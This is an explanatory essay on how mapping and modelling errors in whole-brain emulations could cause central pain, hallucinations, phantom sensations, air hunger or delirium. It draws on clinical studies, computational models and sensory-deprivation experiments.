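In this model, the activity that produces pain is $P = \max(0, M - kL)$, where $M$ is activity in the medial route, $L$ is activity in the lateral route and $k$ is how strongly the lateral route restrains the medial one. Suppose that in a healthy person at rest $M$ is 10 and $kL$ is 12, so $P$ is zero. If a stroke destroys 40 percent of the lateral route, $kL$ falls to 7.2 and $P$ rises to 2.8, so the person is in pain although nothing has touched them. But if the stroke destroys 40 percent of both routes, $M$ falls to 6 and $kL$ to 7.2, so $P$ stays at zero and there is no pain.

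The numbers are invented, but the pattern fits some of the evidence. Lemos and colleagues report that strokes in the side of the medulla seem to cause pain when they damage the spinothalamic tract but spare a second set of pain fibres closer to the middle. The same pattern would also explain why remnants of the tract make pain more likely after a spinal injury.

In a later version of the theory, signals about cold restrain pain. This version predicts that people who can no longer feel cold properly will find cold things painful, as many patients do. An illusion called the thermal grill also supports it. Healthy people who put a hand on alternating warm and cool bars feel a burning pain that neither temperature causes alone.

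The evidence from patients is mixed. Igawa, Osumi and colleagues (2025), in *Pathological features of post-stroke pain*, tested 24 people with central pain, 26 with other kinds of pain after a stroke and 20 with none. At 8°C, half of those with central pain felt the cold less than normal, against 12 and 15 percent of the other groups. At a mild 22°C, 38 percent of those with central pain found the stimulus painful, and nobody else did. However, Igawa and colleagues had partly relied on abnormal sensation to diagnose central pain, which guarantees some of the difference.

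Berati and colleagues found no such pattern. They compared their 16 patients with 14 people who had had a thalamic stroke but no pain, and with 12 healthy people. Sensitivity to heat and cold did not separate the two stroke groups, but touch and pinpricks did:

| Average force on the hand, in millinewtons | Stroke with pain | Stroke without pain | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to feel a touch | 9.9 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
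| Needed for a pinprick to hurt | 42 | 85 | 49 |

The patients in pain were the least sensitive to touch, yet pinpricks hurt them about as easily as they hurt healthy people. The pain-free patients seemed to have lost some sensitivity to pinpricks. This roughly fits the formula if touch signals restrain pain, but the evidence is weak. The groups were small, and both differences narrowly missed statistical significance after the team corrected for the number of tests. The team also tested only the hand, and not every patient had pain there, whereas Igawa and colleagues tested the most painful spot.

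Other results count against the cold theory. Lemos and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study of people with syringomyelia, a disease in which a cavity forms inside the spinal cord and damages the spinothalamic tract. The type of sensation patients had lost did not predict whether they had pain or how bad it was.

### Sensitised neurons

Another explanation, called central sensitisation, is that neurons that survive the damage become too responsive because the transmitter glutamate lets more calcium into them. They would then react strongly to weak signals or fire without any.

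Sensitisation can explain why the pain spreads beyond the areas that have lost sensation, which missing signals alone should not cause. Only 35 percent of the painful body regions in Berati's patients had reduced sensation, and many seemed normal when a doctor examined them. Five patients also had some pain on the side of the body that the stroke should not have affected.

Overexcitable neurons may well contribute to this kind of pain, but drugs that calm neurons throughout the brain don't reliably relieve it. *The Management of Poststroke Thalamic Pain* (Ri, 2022) describes a trial in which lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug, reduced pain more than a placebo did in 27 patients. But two other epilepsy drugs, carbamazepine and levetiracetam, did not work, and pregabalin did no better than a placebo in a study of 219 patients.

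### Abnormal firing in the thalamus

The third explanation concerns how thalamic neurons fire. They have a special calcium channel whose current is

$$I_T = g_T\, m^2 h\,(V - E_{Ca})$$

where $g_T$ is the maximum conductance, $m$ describes how far the channels have opened, $E_{Ca}$ is a constant voltage for calcium and $h$ is the fraction of channels that are ready to open. While a neuron receives steady excitation, its voltage $V$ stays fairly high and $h$ is close to zero, so the neuron passes signals on one spike at a time. If the excitation stops, $V$ drops and $h$ rises. A small disturbance can then open many channels at once, and the neuron fires a rapid burst.

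In one widely used model, the fraction of channels ready to open is $h = 1/(1+e^{(V+81)/4})$ once the voltage $V$, in millivolts, has settled. This gives about 2 percent at −65 millivolts and 18 percent at −75. A stroke that cuts off a thalamic neuron's normal input could therefore make its voltage more negative and cause it to send bursts to the cortex without any stimulus.

Mohanan and colleagues cite a study in mice that traced central pain to overexcitable neurons in the lateral thalamus, with changes in inhibition and calcium channels. In the 1980s Frederick Lenz and colleagues recorded bursts of firing in the thalamus of patients with central pain. But in 1999 Radhakrishnan and colleagues found similar bursts in patients with a movement disorder but no pain. Thalamic neurons also fire in bursts during deep sleep without causing pain. Bursts might cause pain only if they occur in the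 pain pathway while the rest of the brain is awake.

These explanations can all be true at once. Lost inhibition would make neurons more excitable, and lost input would both remove inhibition and prime the thalamus to fire in bursts. Lemos and colleagues also describe a newer theory, in which the insula predicts what the body should feel and compares the prediction with incoming signals. In this theory, when the signals stop or become garbled, the brain becomes more sensitive in order to detect them. Many scans of people with neuropathic pain show an overactive insula, which fits this theory but would also fit most of the competing theories.

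### What these faults would look like in an emulation

A torn tissue section across the brainstem could cut the spinothalamic tract and leave the emulation without normal pain signals from one or both sides of its body. Losing this input probably wouldn't by itself cause pain in the first few hours. An epidural blocks most sensation from the lower body for hours, and people with healthy brains usually feel numb rather than pained. A partial cut is more worrying than a complete one because it can leave a pain pathway working without the signals that normally inhibit it.

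Losing an inhibitory projection is more dangerous because it could cause pain immediately. The thalamic reticular nucleus, a thin sheet of inhibitory neurons wrapped around the thalamus, is an obvious weak point. Osama and colleagues mention that the lateral thalamus may restrain the medial thalamus through it. If software wrongly labelled these neurons as excitatory, they would amplify the signals they should suppress. The same mistake throughout the brain would probably cause a seizure or saturation instead, so the pain depends on the error being local.

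The effect of an error in modelling thalamic neurons depends largely on how much of the thalamus it affects. If a modeller set the resting voltage 10 millivolts too low in every thalamic neuron, the whole thalamus might fire in bursts, and the result would resemble deep sleep. If the error affected only the ventral posterolateral nucleus, the emulation might be awake and in pain. Cruder models built from plain leaky integrate-and-fire neurons avoid this risk because they lack the calcium channel that produces these bursts.

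None of these faults would show up in the virtual body, so software that looked for injuries, or for damage signals entering the spinal cord, would find nothing wrong. Monitoring the cortex would be better, but a detector trained on ordinary pain might still miss central pain. Lemos and colleagues describe one patient whose insula and touch cortex became active when a light touch hurt, while other areas that normally respond to pain did not.

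### Pain that begins weeks later

Central pain often starts long after the damage that causes it. *Repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation restores altered functional connectivity* takes this delay as a sign that the pain network gradually reorganises for the worse. If central pain depends on such slow changes, an emulation with fixed synapses should not develop it.

The best evidence comes from monkeys. In *Late-onset hypersensitivity after a lesion in the ventral posterolateral nucleus*, Nagasaka, Takashima and colleagues (2017) caused a small bleed in this part of the thalamus in four macaques. For the first week, the animals responded to touch and heat on the affected hand as they had before. At four weeks they pulled the hand away from heat sooner than before the injury, and at eight weeks they pulled it away from lighter touches. After 12 weeks, the pressure that made them withdraw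 had fallen to between 27 and 68 percent of its original level. They also rarely used that hand to pick up food.

By two weeks, most of the swelling had gone and the size of the damaged area had stabilised. The sensitivity therefore developed while the injury was hardly changing, as the adaptation theory predicts. In some rodent experiments, however, similar sensitivity appears within a week. The monkey experiment can't show whether the animals also had constant pain.

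In people, the time between a stroke and the pain it causes varies widely. Across studies, the pain begins with the stroke in about a quarter of patients, and between one month and one year afterwards in about four in ten. In Berati's group, 44 percent said it had begun within a day. This figure may be too high, because they were recalling events from two years earlier on average and all had been diagnosed with thalamic pain. An older study that Osama and colleagues cite found immediate pain in only four of 27 patients. Even if the true share is 15 percent, some damage seems to cause pain before the brain has had time to rewire itself.

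Early onset makes lost inhibition a more plausible cause of the pain, because losing inhibition requires no change in the synapses. It doesn't prove that a network with fixed synapses can be in pain, because living synapses can change within minutes. Two of Berati's patients reported pain only 6 to 12 months after the stroke, but the damage distressed them right away by causing unpleasant tingling.

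An emulation with fixed synapses could also adapt before anyone switches it on, while software is fitting those synapses to recordings of the original brain. If the map is missing half the input to the lateral thalamus but the recordings show normal activity there, the software will strengthen the remaining inputs or weaken inhibition until the emulation's activity looks normal. This resembles the homeostatic plasticity that some researchers blame for pain after an injury, but it takes hours of computing instead of weeks. Nobody has tested whether such fitting can recreate central pain, but fixed synapses offer little protection if the software has already adjusted them to compensate for missing input.

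An accurate emulation could also copy an adaptation that had already occurred in the original brain. If the person had central pain, their connectome would include whatever lasting changes sustained it.

### Damage without pain, and pain without distress

Most damage to the sensory pathways causes no pain. According to figures that Park and colleagues cite, 82 percent of stroke patients with sensory loss never develop central pain. In Osama's six-month study, 17 of the 28 people who had lost some sensation of touch, temperature or pinpricks stayed free of central pain. Central pain was more common after damage to the thalamus, affecting 11 of 18 patients, compared with 12 of the 47 whose strokes were elsewhere.

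Damage can also remove the unpleasantness of pain but leave the sensation, as in pain asymbolia. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six patients who developed this condition after damage that included the insula. They could tell sharp from dull, yet they didn't pull away from painful stimuli, and some smiled or laughed during the tests. An emulation with similar damage might report pain accurately but suffer very little from it.

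Leaving out the insula would be an unreliable way to protect an emulation from suffering. Strokes in the posterior insula are a recognised cause of central pain, so similar damage can relieve distress in one person and cause it in another. In 2016 Justin Feinstein and colleagues described a man who still felt pain and found it unpleasant after losing most of the insula, anterior cingulate cortex and amygdala on both sides of his brain.

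The opposite of asymbolia also occurs. In 1999 Markus Ploner and colleagues described a man whose stroke had damaged the cortical areas that locate and identify pain. When they heated his left hand with a laser, he felt something clearly unpleasant somewhere between his fingertips and shoulder, but he couldn't say what kind of feeling it was and did not choose words such as "hot" or "burning". An emulation in this state could suffer yet truthfully answer no when its developers asked whether it felt heat or burning.

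### How specific a fault must be

To cause central pain, a fault must disrupt the pain pathway without destroying it. It has to weaken the restraint on pain signals, or make some neurons in the pathway fire abnormally, while leaving a working route to the parts of the brain that make pain unpleasant. The rest of the brain must also stay conscious. Few random errors will meet all these conditions. Stroke cases suggest that even a large local injury causes central pain only about one time in ten, and perhaps as rarely as one in 40.

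An early emulation will have many faults, however. If each local fault had a 3 percent chance of causing pain, and the faults acted independently, then 20 of them would cause pain somewhere with a probability of

$$1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 46\%$$

This estimate is probably too high for ordinary mapping errors, most of which do far less damage than a stroke. Some faults would also cancel the pain that others caused, for instance by disabling the cortex that receives it. But the calculation shows that even a low risk per fault can add up to a high overall risk in a model with thousands of faults.

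The risk also varies greatly between brain regions. An error in the ventral posterolateral nucleus or the inhibitory neurons around it is far more likely to cause pain than the same error in the visual cortex. Developers could therefore remove much of the risk by proofreading the pain pathway first and by excluding any region with unexplained gaps from automatic tuning until someone has checked it.

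## Hallucinations and phantom sensations from missing input

A brain region that loses its input usually remains active. Some people who lose their sight see faces and figures that aren't there, many people with hearing loss hear ringing, and most people who lose an arm or a leg can still feel it. The first emulations will probably have no eyes, ears or skin, or only crude substitutes, so their builders will often deliberately introduce deafferentation, the loss of sensory input.

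### How neurons make up for lost input

Homeostatic plasticity makes a neuron more responsive when its input drops for hours or days. The neuron's excitatory synapses strengthen or its threshold falls until its usual firing rate returns. *Homeostatic role of heterosynaptic plasticity* describes one form, in which all of a neuron's synapses change by the same factor, so their relative strengths stay the same.

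A simple version of the rule needs only two equations:

$$r = g\,(s + d), \qquad g_{\text{new}} = g + \eta\,(r^* - r)$$

Here $r$ is the neuron's average firing rate, $s$ is background activity that reaches it even in darkness or silence, $d$ is the average additional input from the senses, and $g$ is the gain. The target rate is $r^*$, and $\eta$ sets the speed of the adjustment.

Suppose a neuron in the visual system has $s = 2$, $d = 8$ and $g = 1$, so its target is 10 spikes a second. An eye disease then cuts $d$ to 2, and the rate falls to 4. With $\eta = 0.1$, the first adjustment raises the gain to 1.6 and the rate to 6.4. The second raises the gain to 1.96 and the rate to about 7.8. The gain eventually settles at 2.5, where the rate is 10 again.

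The neuron's average firing rate is back to normal, but the higher gain has also amplified its background activity. In darkness it used to fire twice a second, and now it fires five times a second. Before the disease, that rate would have meant there was something to see. If the rest of the brain still interprets the signal the old way, the person may see something that isn't there.

If the eyes send nothing, the gain has to reach 5, and the neuron then fires as much in darkness as it did on average with the eyes open. But if $s$ is also zero, no gain can restore activity. A model that falls silent without input, like Shiu's fly brain, therefore couldn't hallucinate through a change in gain alone, though it could if its neurons also became easier to fire.

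### A blinded network

Charles Bonnet syndrome is the name for visual hallucinations in people who have lost some or all of their sight but are otherwise mentally well. In *Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, Reichert, Seriès and Storkey (2013) tested whether homeostatic plasticity could produce recognisable hallucinated images rather than just noise. They used deep Boltzmann machines, which are artificial neural networks that learn to generate examples like those they were trained on. They trained one on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and another on images of squares and triangles.

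Each network had an input layer for the image and three further layers. Every unit in those layers was either on or off, with

$$P(\text{on}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x+b)}}, \qquad \Delta b = \eta\,(a^* - a)$$

where $x$ is the input from other units and $b$ is a bias that makes the unit easier or harder to switch on. After training, the team recorded each unit's average activity, $a^*$. From then on, the bias rose whenever the current average $a$ was below that level and fell whenever it was above. The connections stayed fixed.

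When the team replaced the input with a blank image, activity dropped in all three layers and the biases began to rise. After a delay, activity recovered abruptly. The team translated the state of the top layer back into a picture and found well-formed digits, which varied from one run to the next. Patients who suddenly lose their sight also report a delay of hours to days before they hallucinate.

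The blank image was not the only input that had this effect:

- With 10 percent of the pixels randomly set to white, hallucinations appeared sooner and needed less adjustment than with a blank image.
- With a single unchanging picture, the network at first represented it correctly, but eventually represented objects that were not in it.
- With only half of each image blanked, hallucinations stayed within that half and were mostly of shapes small enough to fit there.

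The unchanging picture is the most surprising case, because overall activity was near or above normal when the experiment began. But the units that represented other objects were less active than usual, so they became more excitable until their activity became dominant. A constant input can therefore cause hallucinations even if it is strong.

The same rule also helped the network. When the team blacked out 65 percent of the pixels in ordinary images, the network became much worse at identifying them, but the adjustment restored most of its accuracy. Hallucinations may therefore be a side effect of a mechanism that usually helps people with failing eyes.

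Reichert and colleagues reproduced two further features of the syndrome. Temporarily silencing the first layer after the network had adapted stopped the hallucinations, as magnetic stimulation of early visual cortex had in one patient. They also modelled low acetylcholine by weakening the influence of input from lower layers. This made hallucinations start earlier, which fits reports that they often occur when people are drowsy.

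The model left out colour, movement and the brain's separate pathways for each. It also doesn't explain why only a minority of people with poor sight have complex hallucinations, though Reichert and colleagues suggest that people's neurons may differ in how far they can adjust. A digit in the top layer shows that the network contains the information for an image, but not that anyone is seeing it.

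### A model of tinnitus

Tinnitus is the perception of a sound, often ringing or buzzing, that has no outside source. Schaette and Kempter, in *Development of tinnitus-related neuronal hyperactivity through homeostatic plasticity after hearing loss*, modelled a neuron in the brainstem that receives signals from the auditory nerve. The nerve fires about 50 times a second even in silence, and up to 250 times in response to loud sounds. If its rate is $f$, the neuron's rate is

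$$r = 300\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{g f}{300}\right)$$

which is close to $gf$ for weak input and never exceeds 300 spikes a second. After each kind of damage to the ear, Schaette and Kempter computed the gain that would restore the neuron's average rate to its healthy level of 130.

| Damage | Average rate before adjustment | Gain after adjustment | Rate in silence after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
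| None | 130 | 1 | 50 |
| 30% of inner hair cells lost | 96 | 1.43 | 50 |
| 66% of outer hair cells lost | 92 | 1.54 | 76 |
| Half of the hair cells' sensory bristles damaged | 80 | 1.89 | 62 |

Inner hair cells pass sound on to the nerve. Losing 30 percent of them reduces every signal by the same proportion, so a higher gain corrects the loss exactly. Outer hair cells amplify faint sounds, so losing them leaves more sounds unheard. The nerve's resting rate doesn't change, but the nerve then spends half its time at that rate, compared with 5 percent in a healthy ear. Raising the gain enough to restore average activity therefore makes the signal during silence stronger than it would be in a healthy ear.

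This suggests that sensory signals that are uniformly too weak would do an emulation little harm once its neurons had adjusted. A sense that delivers steady background activity but few real signals would be more likely to cause phantom sensations.

Schaette and Kempter limited the gain to three times its normal value. When more than 67 percent of the inner hair cells are lost, even the maximum gain leaves the neuron less active than it was before the damage. But if the neuron also receives signals from another source, such as touch, the higher gain amplifies those too, and they can keep it overactive even after the ear stops sending signals. An emulation with no ears could therefore have tinnitus caused by signals from the rest of its brain.

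The model's pattern of overactivity resembled recordings from animals with damaged ears. *Predicting tinnitus pitch from patients' audiograms with a computational model* (Schaette and Kempter, 2009) used a later version to predict the pitch of patients' tinnitus from their hearing tests, with some success. The original version omitted inhibitory neurons and the time course of the adjustment, and it can't explain why many people with hearing loss never develop tinnitus.

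Other researchers dispute the mechanism. *Thalamocortical Dysrhythmia* notes a debate over whether higher gain explains tinnitus or only hyperacusis, an oversensitivity to real sounds. *Stochastic Resonance Controlled Upregulation of Internal Noise after Hearing Loss* (Krauss, Tziridis and colleagues, 2016) proposes instead that the auditory system adds internal noise. A little noise can push a faint signal over a neuron's threshold, so this would improve hearing but also produce a phantom sound.

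### Phantom sensations in healthy people

Lost input can cause phantom sensations without any damage to the senses. In *Reversible Induction of Phantom Auditory Sensations through Simulated Unilateral Hearing Loss* (2012), Schaette, Turtle and Munro asked 18 young people with normal hearing to wear an earplug in one ear for a week. Fourteen heard phantom sounds, and 11 still heard them on the seventh day. The sounds were mostly high-pitched, and the plug blocked high pitches most. One person still heard something the day after taking the plug out, and a week later nobody did. However, the volunteers knew they might hear phantom sounds, so some may have noticed faint noises they would otherwise have ignored.

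Blindfolds can cause hallucinations even faster. *A neuroplastic deafferentation hypothesis for bipolar disorder* describes an experiment in which 13 sighted people wore opaque blindfolds for five days. Ten hallucinated, most of them starting within a day. Their hallucinations ranged from spots of light to faces and landscapes.

Some phantom sensations come too quickly for homeostatic plasticity to explain. Schaette and colleagues cite experiments in which people with normal hearing heard sounds like tinnitus after a few minutes in a silent room. Patients with an anaesthetised arm often feel it in a position it isn't in, and this can happen within an hour. An emulation with fixed synapses would avoid the slow increase in gain, but it might still hear faint noises or feel a phantom body soon after it started running.

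The builders of a blind emulation could still create the higher gain themselves, as with the pain pathway, by fitting its parameters to recordings made while the original could see.

### How common these sensations are, and how distressing

Reichert and colleagues estimate that about 15 percent of visually impaired people have complex hallucinations and about half see simple things like dots and flashes. *Understanding healthcare accessibility for military veterans living with Charles Bonnet Syndrome* gives an estimate of 20 percent for the syndrome as a whole. *Quality of life in age-related macular degeneration* cites a large survey with a similar result, in which 282 of 1,420 people with macular disease had hallucinated. The same review notes that people may hide their hallucinations for fear of seeming mad, so surveys probably miss some cases.

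About a third of people with Charles Bonnet syndrome need more help than reassurance and an explanation, according to *Visual hallucinations in neurological and ophthalmological disease*. If a fifth of visually impaired people have the syndrome, roughly 7 percent of all visually impaired people need that extra help. In the survey reported in *Emotional well-being in Charles Bonnet syndrome*, 55 percent of the 126 respondents rated the effect on their lives as negative, and nobody rated it as very pleasant. But most respondents came through charities for people with sight loss, which may hear more from those who are struggling.

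Much of the distress comes from what people think the hallucinations mean. Jones, Ditzel-Finn and colleagues (2021) say in *An overview of psychological and social factors in Charles Bonnet syndrome* that the onset can distress people who take the hallucinations as a sign of neurological disease. The images can also cause practical problems. Some of the 17 people interviewed for *‘Everywhere I turn, I’m blocked’* fell because a hallucination had startled them or hidden a real hazard.

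Tinnitus is more common and usually less troubling. In the population studies pooled by *A Systematic Review on the Genetic Contribution to Tinnitus*, an average of 27 percent of people had it, and 21 percent of those called it annoying, or between 5 and 6 percent of everyone. *Exploring the therapeutic potential of bimodal stimulation for tinnitus* cites a similar proportion worldwide, where more than 120 million of the 740 million adults affected consider it a major problem. It can be very bad for them, and the same review links annoying tinnitus to depression and suicidal thoughts. In a Dutch survey, *Using Different Cutoffs to Define Tinnitus and Assess Its Prevalence*, people scored worst on their sense of control, which is one of Metzinger's marks of suffering.

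These averages may be too low for an emulation, which would lose its hearing completely and all at once. *Non-Monotonic Relation between Noise Exposure Severity and Neuronal Hyperactivity* cites a tinnitus rate of 80 percent among people with sudden hearing loss of unknown cause. Complete deafness might be less risky than severe hearing loss, but the evidence comes from very few people. In *Tinnitus Prevalence in the Adult Population*, 11 of 14 people with severe impairment had tinnitus, compared with 3 of 7 who were completely deaf.

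Phantom limbs are by far the most painful of these conditions. In *Pain After Lower Limb Amputations*, 233 of 351 people (66 percent) still felt the missing part of their leg. In *The prevalence and risk factors for phantom limb pain*, Limakatso, Bedwell and colleagues (2020) pooled earlier studies and estimated that 64 percent of amputees have pain in the missing limb. *A systematic review of the prevalence of postamputation and chronic neuropathic pain* puts the figure at 57 percent for people injured in combat, and in one of the studies it covers, 56 percent rated their phantom pain as at least moderate.

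Whether an emulation without limbs would have phantom pain depends on what causes the pain. In 1995 Herta Flor and colleagues found that people with worse phantom pain had more reorganisation in the cortex for touch. Tamar Makin and colleagues reported nearly the opposite in 2013: people whose cortex had kept a stronger representation of the missing hand had more pain. But in 2014 Apostol Vaso and colleagues injected local anaesthetic close to the spine, around the nerves that had served a missing leg, and the pain temporarily stopped. This suggests that the pain comes from abnormal signals from the cut nerves, which an emulation of a brain alone would not have.

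An emulation could still inherit pain from the person it was copied from. In a later survey in South Africa, also titled *The prevalence and risk factors for phantom limb pain*, Limakatso's group identified persistent pain before amputation as a risk factor. Someone who had lived with a painful leg might therefore be a poor choice to emulate without legs.

### Isolation rooms and flotation tanks

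In 1954 William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott of McGill University described paying students 20 dollars a day to lie on a bed in a small lit room and do nothing. The students wore goggles that let through light but no shapes, had gloves and cardboard cuffs over their hands, and heard a steady hum. Many hallucinated, had trouble thinking and became irritable. Although the pay was good, few lasted more than two or three days.

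Flotation studies seem to contradict this. In 2018 Justin Feinstein and colleagues had 50 people with anxiety or stress-related disorders float for an hour in warm, salty water, in darkness and near silence. Their anxiety fell sharply. The study had no control treatment, so some of the benefit may have come from hoping that floating would help or from resting for an hour. Still, the result shows that a dark, nearly silent tank isn't unbearable in itself, even for anxious people.

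The most obvious difference is duration, since the float lasted an hour and the McGill experiment several days. The McGill students also got constant light and noise, whereas the tank removed as much of both as possible. Floaters still feel their own breathing and heartbeat, which Feinstein thinks may be part of why floating calms them. An emulation without a body would have no breathing or heartbeat to feel.

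Expectation matters as well. In 1964 Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe put volunteers in an ordinary, well-lit room for four hours. Some of them first signed an alarming release form and saw a tray of emergency drugs and a panic button. They showed more of the supposed effects of sensory deprivation than the rest, although nobody was deprived of sensory input. So the McGill results probably overstate what missing input does by itself.

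### Absent, constant, random and contradictory input

An emulation that received nothing from its eyes and ears would probably find the experience strange rather than painful, at least at first. It would feel as if it were in a dark, silent place, perhaps with a phantom body, and might later see or hear things. Most blind or deaf people are not seriously distressed by phantom sensations, but they can usually check what they see or hear against another sense or ask someone. An emulation with no senses at all could do neither, and its hallucinations might be as convincing as a dream.

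Some senses cannot safely be left without input, because the brain treats a missing signal as information. Each inner ear sends a steady signal even when the head is still, and the brain interprets a difference between the two sides as turning. If each side normally sends 90 spikes a second and disease silences one, the difference is as large as in a violent spin. The person feels intense vertigo and nausea, usually for days, until the brain adapts. An emulation that had fixed synapses and had lost one of these nerves in a torn section might feel this for as long as it ran, so removing the other nerve's signal as well would be kinder.

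Missing input from the lungs could be even worse. In 1992 Harold Manning and colleagues studied people with high spinal injuries who depended on ventilators. Smaller breaths gave them air hunger, the feeling of suffocation, even when the carbon dioxide in their blood stayed the same. An emulation might therefore feel that it was suffocating, although it needed no air, if its brainstem sent commands to breathe but received no signals that the chest was moving. This may be the most serious danger of leaving out the body, and simulating the rhythmic signals from the lungs might be enough to prevent it.

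People tend to stop perceiving constant input. An image held perfectly still on the retina disappears within seconds, and people soon stop noticing their clothes. But pain and air hunger don't fade in this way, so the level at which a signal is stuck matters a great deal. Developers who freeze an emulation's inputs should use values recorded while the original was comfortable, and expect hallucinations if the same values continue for days.

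Random input would be tolerable in some sensory nerves and agonising in others. It would probably look like static in vision and sound like a hiss in hearing, though people readily find meaning in noise. In 2001 Harald Merckelbach and Vincent van de Ven played white noise to 44 students and told them that "White Christmas" might be hidden in it. About a third reported hearing the song, although it was never played. Random firing in the fibres that detect injury would be painful. In inherited erythromelalgia, a faulty sodium channel makes these fibres fire too easily, and patients have attacks of severe burning pain. If a software error shuffled the labels on an emulation's sensory nerves, the pressure of a virtual chair could be felt as pain across half its body.

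Input that contradicts the emulation's own movements would most likely be unpleasant but not agonising. In 2005 Candida McCabe and colleagues asked 41 healthy people to move their limbs while a mirror made one limb seem to move differently from how it felt. During the experiment, 27 of them had odd sensations such as tingling or numbness, and some felt aching. Virtual reality makes many people sick when the scene moves but their inner ears detect no movement.

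People adapt to many such conflicts. In the 1890s, the psychologist George Stratton wore lenses that turned his view of the world upside down. He felt sick at first but could get around fairly well within about a week. An emulation with fixed synapses could not adapt, so a delay in its virtual body that was annoying for a minute could become exhausting over a day. Of the faults in sight, hearing and movement, this one would be most worth fixing before a long run. If it couldn't be fixed, disconnecting the virtual body's eyes and ears might be better than leaving them on.

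### Duration and expectation

Most people could probably tolerate a simulated hour of darkness and silence, and some would enjoy it. A week would be much worse, even without hallucinations, because the emulation would be alone and unable to end it. Developers could easily misjudge the time. An emulation running at 100 times normal speed would experience more than 33 days if left on overnight for eight hours.

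More than 75 percent of patients with Charles Bonnet syndrome still hallucinate after five years, according to *Visual hallucinations in neurological and ophthalmological disease*. Their hallucinations become less frequent, and Reichert's network stopped hallucinating when the team let it keep learning from blank images. An emulation that can't learn wouldn't recover this way.

Expectation is much easier to control. Before the scan, researchers can tell the volunteer that the emulation may wake in darkness, feel a body it doesn't have and see things that aren't real. An accurate copy would remember this. It would also help to agree with the volunteer beforehand on a simple signal that will tell the emulation someone is there, such as a tone every few minutes. No one can prepare a mouse this way, so the only protection for animals is to keep the runs short or supply a convincing body.

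## Delirium and errors that affect the whole brain

When an infection, an operation or a failing liver disturbs a person's whole brain, the result is often delirium, a sudden disruption of attention, awareness and thinking. Delirious people may lose track of time and place and see things that aren't there, but they are still conscious. In *Validation of the 4AT for assessing recovery from delirium in older hospital patients*, 75 percent of delirious patients couldn't recite the days of the week backwards without a mistake. Delirium is the nearest human condition to an emulation with small errors everywhere, whose regions all still work, but badly.

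Doctors call the process underlying delirium acute encephalopathy. *Management of severe acute encephalopathy in the ICU* defines it as a brain disturbance that develops rapidly, usually within hours or days, and appears as either delirium or coma. The same illness can make a person confused and then, as it worsens, impossible to rouse. So a moderate global error might distress an emulation, while a larger one might leave it unresponsive.

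Delirium takes two main forms. In the hyperactive form, people are restless and agitated, and may try to leave or pull out their tubes. In the hypoactive form, they lie still, say little and respond slowly. Some people alternate between the two. *Delivering Palliative and Supportive Care for Older Adults with Cancer* calls the hypoactive form the hardest to diagnose, although it is the most common form in people with advanced cancer who need hospital care for poorly controlled symptoms. A delirious emulation might also be quiet, and its developers might notice only that it answered slowly.

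### Slower rhythms and weaker coordination

In a healthy, waking adult, electrodes on the scalp mostly record beta rhythms (13 to 25 cycles a second) at the front of the head and alpha rhythms (8 to 13) at the back, according to *Bedside EEG for rapid diagnosis of delirium*. In delirium, slower waves become more prominent. *Quantitative electroencephalography characteristics in delirium with various etiologies* (Van der A, Fleischmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 173 delirious patients with 204 patients without delirium at three hospitals in Germany and the Netherlands. The patients had had strokes or heart surgery, or had other illnesses, such as infections. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, so a value of 1 means a difference about as large as the usual variation between patients.

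| Measure | Delirious patients compared with others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant frequency | −0.81 | −1.50 to −0.13 |
| Share of delta waves (0.5–4 cycles a second) | +1.44 | 0.61 to 2.26 |
| Share of theta waves (4–8) | +0.39 | −0.01 to 0.80 |
| Share of alpha waves (8–13) | −0.48 | −1.20 to 0.25 |
| Share of lower beta waves (13–20) | −1.72 | −2.46 to −0.97 |

Patients with delirium had more delta and less beta activity, whether the cause was a stroke, surgery or another illness. Different disturbances may therefore produce a similar brain state. If the same is true of emulations, the size of a global error may matter more than its source.

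The evidence on coordination between regions is weaker. A common measure is the phase lag index, which compares the timing of two signals:

$$\text{PLI} = \left|\,\text{average of } \operatorname{sign}(\sin \Delta\phi)\,\right|$$

Here $\Delta\phi$ is the phase difference, or how far one signal is ahead of the other within a cycle. The index is 1 if one signal always leads and 0 if each leads half the time. *Electroencephalogram Features of Perioperative Neurocognitive Disorders in Elderly Patients* describes a study of heart surgery patients in which the median index for alpha rhythms was 0.120 with delirium and 0.140 without. The difference is small, since one signal leads 56 percent of the time at an index of 0.120 and 57 percent at 0.140.

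Other early studies also found weaker coordination, but *Electroencephalogram measured functional connectivity for delirium detection* found only four studies on the question, three of them with 25 or fewer participants. Van der A and colleagues found no consistent difference in the index in their much larger group.

The location of the slow waves may matter too. *The perioperative sensory–cognitive interface*, a review of brain-imaging research, notes that slow waves at the front of the brain also occur after surgery in people who aren't delirious. In one group of 70 patients, delirium appeared when these waves spread towards the back and connections between regions broke down. In another study, delirious patients had weaker brain responses to unexpected sounds. A model fitted to their recordings suggested that higher auditory areas sent weaker signals back to the primary auditory cortex.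 If those signals carry predictions about what a person should be hearing, weakening them could make ordinary sounds harder to interpret.

### Possible causes

In 2011 the anaesthetist Robert Sanders proposed that delirium occurs when extra inhibition breaks up a brain network that is already weak. In his account, age or dementia reduces the brain's connections, and then inflammation, sedatives or lack of sleep increases inhibition until regions can no longer work together. The person would become agitated or quiet depending on which connections fail. *Preoperative Cholinergic Signatures Drive Segregated Brain Architecture in Postoperative Delirium* explains that, on this theory, delirium begins once connectivity falls below a critical threshold. An emulation that had lost many long axons to split errors might be close to that threshold from the start, so even a slight excess of inhibition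 could make it delirious.

Only limited evidence suggests that a weak network precedes delirium. In *Quantitative Electroencephalogram Changes before and after Postoperative Delirium*, Van der A, Lodema and colleagues (2026) recorded EEGs from 330 people before major surgery. The 59 who later became delirious already had weaker coordination in the beta range, but the other measures did not clearly differ. Three months after surgery, the recordings showed no lasting change linked to delirium, which is a hopeful sign that a brain can return to normal once the disturbance ends.

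An older explanation is a shortage of acetylcholine, since drugs that block it can cause delirium. But the Monarch Initiative's *Subacute Delirium* cites a trial in which rivastigmine, which raises acetylcholine, did not shorten delirium in critically ill patients and may have increased deaths. A simple shortage is therefore unlikely to explain most cases in intensive care, although restoring acetylcholine may come too late to undo the effects of losing it.

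Delirium can also begin when neurons run short of energy. *Recent advances in postoperative delirium in elderly patients* reports that older people's risk of cognitive complications after surgery rises significantly if oxygen saturation in part of the brain drops below 60 percent.

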